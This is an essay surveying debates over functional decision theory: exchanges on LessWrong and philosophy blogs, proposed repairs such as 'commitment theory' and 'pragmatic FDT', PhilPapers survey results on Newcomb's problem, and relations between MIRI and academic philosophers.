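The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who posts on LessWrong as omnizoid, started a longer and more hostile dispute in 2023 when he used FDT as an example in an article arguing that Yudkowsky is often confidently wrong. A LessWrong user called Heighn replied, and the two exchanged several posts, including *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* (2023). In the last of them, *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* (2023), the blogger wrote that the crux was Heighn's view that asking what to do and asking what type of agent to be are the same question, because the only way to do something is to be an agent that does it.

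The blogger's counterexample was a predictor who creates only people she expects to cut off their own legs. A person who already exists gains nothing by cutting them off. Heighn answered that the predictor had also run the person's decision procedure in her head, and that refusing there would have prevented the person's creation. Schwarz's Procreation case had raised the same issue, and neither side found a new argument.

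In June 2026 he published a fuller attack, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. Much of it restates objections by Schwarz and MacAskill, including the Bomb case, the two calculators and the charge that it begs the question to claim FDT gets more utility. In a new version of the leg case, the predictor wakes a sleeping person only if she expects him to cut off his leg thirty years later.

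His best new argument concerns repairs to FDT, which needs an account of how other people's algorithms would differ if the agent's own algorithm returned something else. One option is to use ordinary conditional probability, such as the probability that the others cooperate given that the agent's algorithm returns "cooperate". Bentham's Bulldog points out that this turns FDT into updateless EDT. The repaired theory would also forbid smoking in the lesion case, since learning that one's algorithm returns "smoke" is evidence of the lesion.

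A second repair counts only the agent's effect on other algorithms, so it excludes the lesion, which isn't an algorithm. He answers with a case in which the lesion is harmless but an algorithm looks for it. When the algorithm finds the lesion, it damages the person's health and makes her more likely to smoke. Under the repaired theory she should abstain, which FDT's defenders don't want. He concludes that FDT needs a measure of similarity between algorithms that doesn't reduce to correlation, and he can't see what it could be.

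The argument makes it hard to treat the missing measure as a detail to fill in later. But a reader on LessWrong suggested a way to avoid relying on correlations in at least some cases. Suppose a program in a red room faces a twin in a blue room, and the twin's code is in a language that differs only in swapping capital and small letters. The program assumes that FDT cooperates in its own situation. If it swaps "red" and "blue" throughout the record of that computation, the record is still valid. The program can also prove that translating the code doesn't change what the code does, so it can conclude that the twin cooperates too. This method only covers twins that a proof can connect, which excludes the blogger's own example of his brother and a predictor with a rough model of the agent. It also doesn't solve the problem of spurious proofs.

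He also describes a case he considers paradoxical. An agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against someone who has had the same psychology as her until then, and who defects. If she ought to defect as well, the two run the same algorithm, so she ought to cooperate. But if she cooperates, they run different algorithms, so she ought to defect. A defender of FDT can avoid the paradox by settling whether the algorithms are the same before asking what she should do. If they are, cooperating is right under FDT, and the other player's defection shows that neither player follows FDT.

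One sympathetic reader who commented on the June post disputed the claim that no fact settles whether two objects run the same algorithm. The reader recommended an account by the philosopher David Chalmers, on which an object runs a program only if its parts would change state as the program specifies for any input, including inputs it never receives. This would exclude most accidental matches, such as MacAskill's example of the US economy. An object could still run several programs at once, though, and FDT would need a way to determine which of them matters. The same reader found Bomb a difficult case but thought critics should admit that FDT contains interesting ideas instead of calling it "devoid of genuine content".

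Both the 2023 and 2026 posts appeal to expert opinion. In June 2026 the blogger first wrote that only one academic decision theorist, Ben Levinstein, accepts FDT, then corrected the number to zero. Levinstein had defended the theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, so he may have changed his mind, but the correction gives no source or reasons. A LessWrong commenter had objected in 2023 that so few people study Newcomb's problem that their agreement shows little. Their agreement does show that MIRI's arguments have failed to persuade most of the specialists who examined them.

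The two sides already agreed about how FDT agents fare in Newcomb's problem and under blackmail. Another commenter in 2023 asked the blogger to explain the dispute to a foreigner who had never heard the word "rational". A third reader answered that "useful" could replace it, and that the most useful act may differ from the one the most useful decision algorithm recommends. This is close to MacAskill's distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. Two proposals that followed the June 2026 post also start from that distinction.

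### Commitment theory

The first came from Elias Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, posted on 8 July 2026. Everyone agrees that a person who can commit to refusing blackmail before anyone threatens her should do so. Schwarz had called the same point about Newcomb's problem uncontroversial. Schmied asks why anyone should wait for a particular threat, since a person could commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. He calls this the "great commitment" and argues that someone who makes it will act as FDT recommends.

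Schmied calls the study of such commitments "commitment theory" and tests it on a modified version of Bomb. Left contains a visible live bomb, and Right contains a glitter bomb that will take hours to clean up. The predictor has forecast what the agent would do on seeing the live bomb, which removes the ambiguity in MacAskill's version. Schmied's agent weeps, reaches for Right, and finally takes Left because she won't betray her past self. He hopes this makes her choice intelligible even to readers who think it irrational.

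FDT's defenders would have to stop calling such acts rational, at least at the start of a conversation. They would also have to set aside claims about being an algorithm or controlling the past. Academic theorists would keep CDT or EDT as the standard for acts, but have to accept that people can bind themselves by making a resolution, and that working out the right commitments is a serious subject. Schmied offers this separation as a first step. He doesn't think it holds up in the end, and believes a full defence of taking Left requires metaphysics.

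In the LessWrong thread *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Wei Dai wrote that settling what "rational" means matters more to him than making the theory's recommendations palatable. He wouldn't concede that people should force themselves to be irrational until somebody had ruled out a simpler account in which they should always do what is rational. Schmied suggested calling the two subjects two facets of rationality, but Dai worried that a convenient compromise might leave people more confused later.

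Kenny Easwaran, who had attended MIRI's 2013 workshop, gave the clearest reply from an academic decision theorist. In a comment on Schmied's blog, he went beyond the pluralism he had allowed for in *Synthese* and wrote that CDT is right about acts and FDT is right about decision algorithms. He compared the conflict between them to the way the best moral rules can require an act that isn't the best available. He said he had been making this point in academic papers, including a recent one with Levinstein and Ted Shear. Schmied replied that FDT's defenders make the stranger claim that the act FDT recommends is itself correct.

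Yudkowsky rejected both accounts. He told Easwaran that FDT selects the best output for a fixed algorithm rather than comparing algorithms one might have had. He objected to Schmied that a CDT agent that makes a grand commitment becomes what LessWrong calls "Son-of-CDT", which differs from FDT. The agent commits because of what the commitment will cause, so it has no reason to include forecasts already made. If the predictor filled the boxes last week, the agent still takes both. It also loses races in which each agent tries to commit before the other.

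Schmied answered that nobody has yet predicted human beings accurately enough for this to matter to them. That may be true, but it doesn't help with Bomb if the long-dead predictor made her forecast before the commitment. One of his readers similarly said that the commitment would make a person updateless only about things she learns afterwards.

Other readers doubted that anyone could keep such a commitment. One said they would honour it if it cost a few hundred dollars, but not if it meant burning to death. Another thought that people get by without extreme commitments and might lock in bad ones. This reader thought that future AIs would be better placed to consider such commitments, and that the older dispute between CDT and EDT could matter more. Unlike a CDT agent, an EDT agent might cooperate with distant civilisations because its choices are evidence about theirs.

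Schmied's sequence *Decision theory and metaphysics* moves on from commitments to the claims he had set aside. In comments on its second part, *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (2026), Dai said that updatelessness about ordinary facts fits well with the view that other possible worlds exist, but that updatelessness about logical facts lacks such a clear basis. Schmied suggested treating a calculation as an experience that could be mistaken. An agent who believes that the twentieth digit of pi is even might be a deluded copy in a world where it is odd. A commenter, drawing on a 2023 draft by Martín Soto, objected that the agent could check the digit in its head. A predictor simulating the odd case would have to falsify part of the agent's thinking, and nobody has a principled way to say which part.

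### Pragmatic FDT

The other proposal, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), also answers Bentham's Bulldog. Its author, who claims to be "just barely" a published academic decision theorist, gives up on defining when two algorithms are the same. Instead, the agent looks only for matches it can construct and test. Two functions match if relabelling the inputs and outputs of one gives the other, so MacAskill's two calculators match because adding or removing the minus sign turns one's outputs into the other's.

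1. Work out which act CDT recommends and what it is worth.
2. Look for parts of the world that probably match the agent's own decision process.
3. For each match, find the choice that would be worth most if the matching process responded accordingly, allowing for the chance that the match isn't real.
4. Make the best such choice if it is worth more than the act from step 1. Otherwise, follow CDT.

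The agent finds matches by ordinary methods, such as comparing code, searching for inputs on which two processes differ, and testing a predictor with randomised trials. A match with the US economy is harmless unless somebody can find it and profit from it. The agent takes one box when the predictor runs a simulation, but takes two when the predictor reads a gene, because the agent finds no match in that case.

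As written, the rule has a gap. Suppose the agent is almost certain that it will take one box, and therefore that box B is full. In step 1, CDT values taking both boxes at almost $1,001,000. That is more than the $1,000,000 it can get from any match, so the agent takes both. But if it expects to take both, it should expect box B to be empty, and then step 4 favours taking only one. To avoid going back and forth, the agent would have to value two-boxing on the assumption that the match is real, which makes two-boxing worth only $1,000.

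In response to MacAskill's objection about sudden jumps, *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* accepts that the advice changes more than once. An agent takes two boxes against a predictor who relies on nationality, and one box against a predictor who simulates the agent well. If the agent can tell when it is inside the simulation, it takes one box there and two in reality, and collects $1,001,000. The advice changes where a usable match appears or disappears, which is less arbitrary than changing with how much the predictor resembles a person.

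The post recasts Bomb as a story about ransomware, structured like Schwarz's Blackmail. A criminal attacks a company's data only if she expects the company to pay, but very rarely she misjudges and attacks one that refuses. Critics judge the refusal on that one occasion, while defenders judge the policy of refusing, and the post leaves open which side is using "rational" correctly. MacAskill accepts that the policy is good, so the comparison doesn't answer him. Demski had also put the dispute in terms of game theory. Even earlier, MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) quoted a correspondent who thought FDT might be a way to state games with good predictors clearly enough for ordinary game theorists to solve them.

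### Live conversation and comment threads

Participants in the 2021 chat found misunderstandings faster than people in the threads did. Carlsmith described what he thought the MIRI position was and asked whether he was getting closer, and Demski told him which part was wrong. The mistake Demski corrected, that FDT compares whole algorithms, is close to the one Yudkowsky attributed to Easwaran five years later. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the people in the chat were on friendly terms and Carlsmith already found one-boxing attractive.

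In the 2023 debate, omnizoid and Heighn argued repeatedly about MacAskill's example of a predictor who fills a box after looking at a physical process, S. Heighn said that the prediction doesn't depend on the decision function, and omnizoid said that it does. A commenter then sketched the causal graph and asked whether any arrow ran from the person's decision theory to S. Omnizoid answered that the predictor looks at the brain, including the theory in it. The commenter replied that this was a different case. The two had been discussing different examples, which an outsider is less likely to notice in a private chat.

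Some threads also led to concessions, mostly on narrow points. One reader showed Schmied that his agent had miscalculated in Bomb, and he corrected it. Another persuaded him that a person can have reason to cooperate with distant, similar agents without being updateless, and he agreed to rewrite a footnote. When Dai asked whether he had tried his approach in conversation, Schmied said he hadn't, because few people near him wanted to discuss decision theory. Bentham's Bulldog has often argued about it in person in the Bay Area, but those arguments left no record. In *Anyone want to debate publicly about FDT?*, an AI alignment researcher offered to debate and said the critic's arguments were hard to answer because he treated so many disputed claims as obvious.

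Votes on LessWrong posts are a poor guide to who was right, because readers may vote for a post they find clear, useful or fair even if they disagree with it. LessWrong's index of posts on FDT shows 171 points for Carlsmith's essay, 97 for MacAskill's critique and 58 for the MIRI chat. Most of the replies to MacAskill's critique disagreed with him.

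## Evidence of influence in surveys, citations and later philosophy

Philosophers' answers to Newcomb's problem barely changed between 2009 and 2020. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed the profession in both years, and their results come closest to measuring whether philosophers' views changed during these exchanges. But the surveys asked only whether to take one box or two, which leaves out most of what MIRI and its critics disagree about. Later papers that discuss functional decision theory (FDT), and remarks that people in each field made about the other, cover some of what the surveys miss.

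### The PhilPapers surveys

The question in both the 2009 and 2020 PhilPapers surveys was "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?", with no description of the boxes or the predictor. Philosophers could accept an answer, lean toward it, or give another response, such as that they were undecided. In 2009, 931 faculty members at 99 departments took part. PhilPapers' *Preliminary Survey results* lists 198 for one box, 292 for two, and 441 under "other", which included people who skipped the question or didn't know the problem. In autumn 2020, Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers from a much wider range of departments, and 1,785 completed the survey.

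The share of respondents who chose one-boxing was 21% in the 2009 survey and 31% in the 2020 survey, but PhilPeople warns readers not to compare the two sets of results. The 2020 figure in its *Survey Results* leaves out 714 people who skipped the question or weren't familiar enough with the problem. Counting them lowers the share to 18.7%. PhilPeople offers a separate comparison that uses similar departments and the older way of counting.

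| Survey and group | People | One box | Two boxes | Other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2009, 99 departments | 931 | 21.3% | 31.4% | 47.4% |
| 2020, everyone who answered the question | 1,071 | 31.2% | 39.0% | 30.8% |
| 2020, comparable departments, counted as in 2009 | 648 | 20.1% | 31.2% | 48.7% |

(The second row adds up to more than 100% because people could endorse both answers.)

PhilPeople measures change by "swing", which compares each answer's share with the average share of all the answers, so that a general rise in "other" responses doesn't look like a loss for one side. At comparable departments, the swing was half a percentage point toward two boxes. Bourget and Chalmers also followed the people who answered in both years. In that group, one-boxing fell from 23.1% to 21.7% and two-boxing from 35.0% to 33.5%, so there was almost no swing. The same people's answers to most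 of the survey's other questions also changed little, so a philosopher who changed sides on Newcomb's problem would have been unusual whatever the cause.

Decision theory specialists favour two boxes much more strongly than their colleagues do. In 2009, according to the LessWrong post *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, 19 of 31 specialists chose two boxes and 8 chose one. Another post, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, reports that 73% of 48 specialists chose two boxes in 2020 and 21% chose one. Among the 22 at comparable departments, the shares were 73% and 23%. The post treats one-boxing as correct and so concludes that academic decision theory "seems to have gotten worse". The samples are too small to show a trend in either direction. If two or three of those 22 people had answered differently, the two-box share would have been about the same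 as in 2009.

### Changes that the question could not detect

Neither survey included a question about causal decision theory (CDT), evidential decision theory (EDT) or FDT. A philosopher who gave up EDT for FDT between the surveys would have answered "one box" both times. Someone who came to share Kenny Easwaran's view, that CDT is right about acts and FDT about decision algorithms, could have kept answering "two boxes", as could someone whom MIRI had convinced that nobody should build a two-boxing AI. A question about the transparent boxes would have revealed more, because of the three theories, only FDT recommends leaving the $1,000 when both boxes are full.

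The exchanges also involved too few people to affect a survey of the whole profession much. If all thirteen philosophers who spoke at the 2015 Cambridge conference had taken part in the 2020 survey, and the conference had converted every one of them from two boxes to one, the one-box share of the 1,071 answers would have been 1.2 percentage points higher. Thirteen converts would noticeably change the result among the 48 specialists, but respondents were anonymous unless they chose otherwise, so outsiders can't tell which participants in the exchanges are in that group.

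The second survey was also poorly timed. It ran from 15 October to 16 November 2020, five months after the *Journal of Philosophy* published *Cheating Death in Damascus* and before the special issue of *Synthese* came out. Anyone who learned about FDT from the journals would have had little time to think about it. The survey can rule out a large shift toward one-boxing before late 2020, but not one since then.

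The 2020 survey provides some evidence against one explanation of the dispute. Some people think it depends mainly on whether a person identifies with her algorithm or with her body, and Nate Soares suggested something similar in his notes on Joe Carlsmith's essay. If so, one would expect decision theorists, who mostly take two boxes, to identify with their bodies. But 67% of the 18 specialists in the comparable departments who answered the question held that personal identity is psychological, against 44% of philosophers in those departments. Only 8% of 12 specialists thought that replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation would kill the person, compared with 54% of philosophers.

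*2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* concludes that either the explanation is wrong or the specialists haven't followed their view of identity to its conclusion. But the specialists may have a better answer, since someone can believe they would survive as an emulation and still deny that a second emulation, running in another room, is them or does what they decide. The samples are tiny, but they count against the idea that two-boxers are simply attached to their bodies.

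### LessWrong's own consensus

LessWrong's members were even less divided than the specialists. In the forum's 2012 survey, 726 people chose one box and 78 chose two, a ratio of about nine to one. The other 379 were unsure, didn't understand the problem or gave no answer. The survey took place a year before the first MIRI workshop with an academic philosopher, so it can't show whether the meetings changed anyone's mind.

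*Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* treats the disagreement between these groups and philosophers as a reason for LessWrong's members to doubt themselves. Among philosophy undergraduates, 18% chose one box and 16% two. Faculty favoured two boxes by about three to two, and decision theorists by more than two to one. This could mean that studying the arguments persuades people to take two boxes, or that people who already favour two boxes are more likely to become decision theorists. LessWrong's preference for one box is similarly ambiguous. Almost every post on the subject had argued for one-boxing or assumed it, which may have persuaded members, but readers who disliked the forum's way of thinking may also have left.

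The post's author guessed that new graduate students would shift somewhat toward one-boxing if they read about programs that cooperate by proof, but not enough to reach LessWrong's nine-to-one ratio. Several philosophers had also told the author that causal models with nodes for logical uncertainty, which FDT later relied on, were a meaningful contribution. The author didn't report that any of them had changed their answer to Newcomb's problem. One commenter proposed a better test, in which the problem would be put to people who resembled LessWrong's readers but had never seen it discussed there.

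Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein later collected all the polls on Newcomb's problem they could find. In these polls, professional philosophers usually favour two boxes, while most other groups lean toward one. LessWrong's preference for one box is therefore common outside philosophy, and only the size of its majority needs a special explanation.

### FDT in an argument against evidential decision theory

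Isaacs and Levinstein (2023) use FDT, without accepting it, to address an old dispute about EDT in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, a paper for *Philosophers' Imprint*. In 1981 David Lewis charged that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", because its followers choose acts that bring good news even when the acts do nothing to make the news good. His example was taking one box. Isaacs and Levinstein think the charge is right but the example is wrong. An FDT agent also takes one box, but not for the sake of the news, so one-boxing alone doesn't show that Lewis's charge against EDT is correct.

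To explain this, they divide the facts about a situation into upstream factors, K, which the agent can't influence, and downstream factors, C, which she can. In the notation used earlier:

```
EDT    U(a) = Σ  P(K | a)  Σ  P(C | K, a) × u(K, C, a)
CDT    U(a) = Σ  P(K)      Σ  P(C | K, a) × u(K, C, a)
```

In EDT, the act can change the probability of the upstream factors, while in CDT it can't. FDT's formula has the same form as CDT's, but different facts count as upstream because FDT is based on what depends on the agent's decision procedure, including through influence that isn't causal. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent classes the contents of box B as upstream (K), and an FDT agent classes them as downstream (C). This formulation presents FDT to academic readers as a close relative of CDT and avoids describing the agent as an algorithm, which had put some of them off. The classification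 still depends on the unfinished account of what a decision procedure influences.

Isaacs and Levinstein then offer a case that they think does show EDT to be at fault. John's captors have secretly tossed a fair coin. They will free him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. First they put him through two rounds in a cell, and in each round a light flashes either red or green. The probability of red is 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure the light is red in any later round. His captors then erase his memory of the round. He is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red, and he now sees red.

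1. If he doesn't pay, the red light is ordinary evidence, and he should be 90% sure that he will be tortured.
2. If he pays, the two flashes are either red and red or green and red.
3. In the red-red case the chance of torture is 90%, because the first flash was real evidence and the second was rigged.
4. In the green-red case the two flashes cancel out, and the chance is 50%.
5. He doesn't know which case he is in, so if he pays, his probability of torture lies somewhere between 50% and 90%.

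Paying is therefore good news, and EDT recommends it. Suppose John weights each point at which he might be seeing red only by how likely it is. His probability of torture is then about 86.7% if he pays, and EDT recommends paying if he would give up more than about $60 to avoid torture, even if he ends up paying twice. But paying only makes the light less reliable. CDT and FDT both recommend that he keep his money, because neither his act nor his decision procedure affects the coin.

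The case relies on a disputed view about evidence. Some philosophers hold that learning about one's own place in time can't provide evidence about what the world is like. On their view, John learns from the red light only that at least one flash is red. He should then be 83.9% sure of torture whether he pays or not, and EDT no longer recommends paying. Isaacs and Levinstein answer that this view has odd consequences. If the captors replaced each green flash with green, green, red, and each red flash with green, red, red, John would be certain to see both colours, and the view would imply that he learned nothing about the coin from the flashes. They also offer a version with twins for readers who object to the loss of memory.

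They compare John with an EDT agent who faces Newcomb's problem and can pay $1 to avoid being told what is in box B. She pays because she knows that if she learned the contents, she would take both boxes, and that the predictor would probably have foreseen this. This looks foolish too, but paying protects her from a later choice that she already regards as a mistake, whereas John has no such choice to guard against. They think XOR Blackmail, the termite case, also supports Lewis's charge, but less strongly than John's case, which needs no extraordinary predictor.

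By 2023 a MIRI test case and MIRI's theory, FDT, had both appeared in an argument among philosophers about something else. The influence is modest. Yoaav Isaacs and Ben Levinstein also cite Christopher Meacham's theory, which recommends taking one box too, so they could have made their point about Lewis without FDT. Levinstein had also visited MIRI in 2015 and defended FDT in print, so the paper isn't evidence that the theory had spread to people with no connection to MIRI. His tone had changed by 2023, when he and Isaacs wrote "whatever the merits or demerits" of the theory without assessing them. That fits the report that he no longer accepts it, though two authors who disagreed about FDT would write the same way.

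### Hedden's counterfactual theory

Isaacs and Levinstein refer to the philosopher Brian Hedden for a more exact account of how EDT and CDT differ. Hedden distinguishes causing something from making a difference to it. In his own theory, counterfactual decision theory, the value of an act depends on what would happen if the agent did it. Suppose two people each press a button, and either press is enough to open a door. Each press arguably helps to cause the opening, but the door would have opened without it, so under Hedden's theory neither person has a reason to press.

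Wolfgang Schwarz thought that the FDT paper often seemed to ask this question too. FDT and Hedden's theory share the idea that causation doesn't matter in itself. Hedden also accepts that in a deterministic world, the past or the laws of nature would have been different if one had acted differently, which is close to what Carlsmith says about controlling the past. But it doesn't follow that the forecast would have been different. On the usual reading of "if she had taken one box", the forecast would have been the same, so on Hedden's theory the agent should take both boxes. FDT reaches the opposite answer only by using a logical counterfactual. Hedden's theory therefore resembles FDT, but its existence isn't evidence of MIRI's influence.

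### What people in each field said about the other

Hilary Greaves, the Oxford philosopher who supervised Samuel Barnett's thesis, said in an interview that nobody had written up functional, timeless or updateless decision theory as precisely as CDT and EDT had been. She couldn't tell whether they were a real competitor or "just some intriguing ideas" that might one day lead to one. Her criticism is milder than Schwarz's or William MacAskill's because it doesn't depend on finding FDT's advice absurd. FDT's defenders largely agree that the theory is underspecified.

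In 2019 someone quoted Greaves's remark to Buck Shlegeris, who worked at MIRI, and asked whether academic experts really were so sceptical. Shlegeris replied that he found the critiques by MacAskill and Schwarz unpersuasive. He admitted that disagreeing with the most obvious experts is "always tricky", but he thought he understood their arguments and that they had missed some of the reasons for FDT. He also thought Schwarz was probably right that the FDT paper had neglected earlier academic work. He guessed that academic decision theorists care less than he does about which theory would have good results if built into an agent.

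A reader sympathetic to CDT agreed with that guess but drew a different conclusion. This reader didn't want anyone to build an AI that always followed CDT, and knew of no other supporter of CDT who wanted that. Like MacAskill, the reader took CDT to be a criterion of rightness rather than a decision procedure. The reader concluded that people who work on AI safety have little reason to read the academic literature, because the rival criteria mostly lead to the same choice about what to build.

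Rob Bensinger of MIRI thought this conceded too much. He denied that MIRI was worried about somebody programming CDT into an AI by mistake. MIRI studied decision theory because the strange advice of CDT and EDT suggested that people had misunderstood something basic about how decisions work. He thought academic philosophers were well placed to find out what it was. He also placed FDT in an academic tradition, the "success-first" approach that Preston Greene had described.

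Bensinger also argued that letting CDT agents rewrite themselves doesn't fix the theory. He imagined a CDT agent who does this at 20 and later has to decide whether to vote with a group of like-minded people. She would cooperate with them to the extent that they came to think alike after she turned 20, but ignore similarities dating from childhood. He saw no principled reason for such a cutoff. The reader replied that she would ignore the later similarities too, since changing only herself wouldn't cause anyone else to vote differently. This seems right unless the others can observe or predict what she has become. But the reader then became less sure that all the theories recommend the same AI designs, because they might disagree about when machines should cooperate without causal contact. Such a disagreement would give AI researchers a reason to care which criterion is correct.

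They ended with conflicting intuitions. Bensinger counted it against CDT that the theory implies its followers should abandon it. The reader thought it a bigger flaw that an updateless theory can require people to do something they know will make things worse, as in MacAskill's Bomb case. The reader also pointed out that moral philosophers seldom reject a theory just because it implies that people should not follow it. When someone else asked whether there is a correct criterion at all, the reader conceded that there might not be.

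### Wei Dai on LessWrong's opinion of philosophers

Wei Dai thinks his community has been too dismissive of philosophers. In 2019 he suggested that philosophers might be staying away from AI safety because they didn't know which of its problems they could help with. His list, *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to*, begins with decision theory, including the standard academic debates, logical counterfactuals, and games between programs that can read each other's code. One commenter agreed that philosophers could help but had an almost completely different list, which started with what it means for a system to have goals and didn't mention decision theory.

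Dai later blamed part of the problem on Yudkowsky's early influence. He thought Yudkowsky had passed on several attitudes to people working on AI safety, including that decision theory was the most important unsolved philosophical problem in the field, that academic philosophers aren't very good at their jobs, and that the problems are easy enough for AI researchers to solve along the way. Dai had argued against these attitudes, but admitted that he might not have tried hard enough because he had benefited from the audience they gave him for his ideas on decision theory.

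He didn't conclude that academic philosophy is in good shape. He thinks it has various failings, but that the problems really are hard, and that a shortage of competent philosophers is a reason to delay advanced AI rather than a licence to rely on one's own views. He compared AI companies without professional philosophers to a company that tries to build a fusion reactor with engineers and no physicists. (The only exception he knew of was Amanda Askell.)

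The replies included some considered defences of the attitude Dai criticised. One researcher argued that academic philosophers had lacked the right tools, and that theoretical computer science now makes their problems tractable. Another commenter mostly agreed with Dai but thought that slow publication and the pursuit of prestige made established philosophers hard to redirect, and preferred to teach philosophy to AI researchers or recruit new graduates. On that view, even a philosopher whom MIRI had persuaded might have had little professional reason to work on FDT.

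### MIRI's change of direction

MIRI published most of its decision theory before it turned to public outreach and governance. It also began keeping research private some time after Greaves's interview, so outside philosophers had less to read, criticise or cite. People who once worked on the subject there still discuss it, and Yudkowsky was defending FDT in comment threads as late as July 2026. But the newest proposals for restating or repairing the theory, Elias Schmied's "commitment theory" and "pragmatic FDT", appeared in blog posts by people writing independently.

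Philosophers' criticism doesn't seem to have caused the change. Shlegeris was unmoved by it, and Bensinger thought that academics ought to be doing more of this work. According to Dai, Yudkowsky now opposes racing to build a friendly AI before somebody builds a dangerous one. That is a change of mind about strategy, which is compatible with accepting everything in the FDT paper. Bensinger said MIRI had little contact with academics because it "just isn't very good at dialoguing with philosophers" and had too many other priorities to put in the effort he would have liked.
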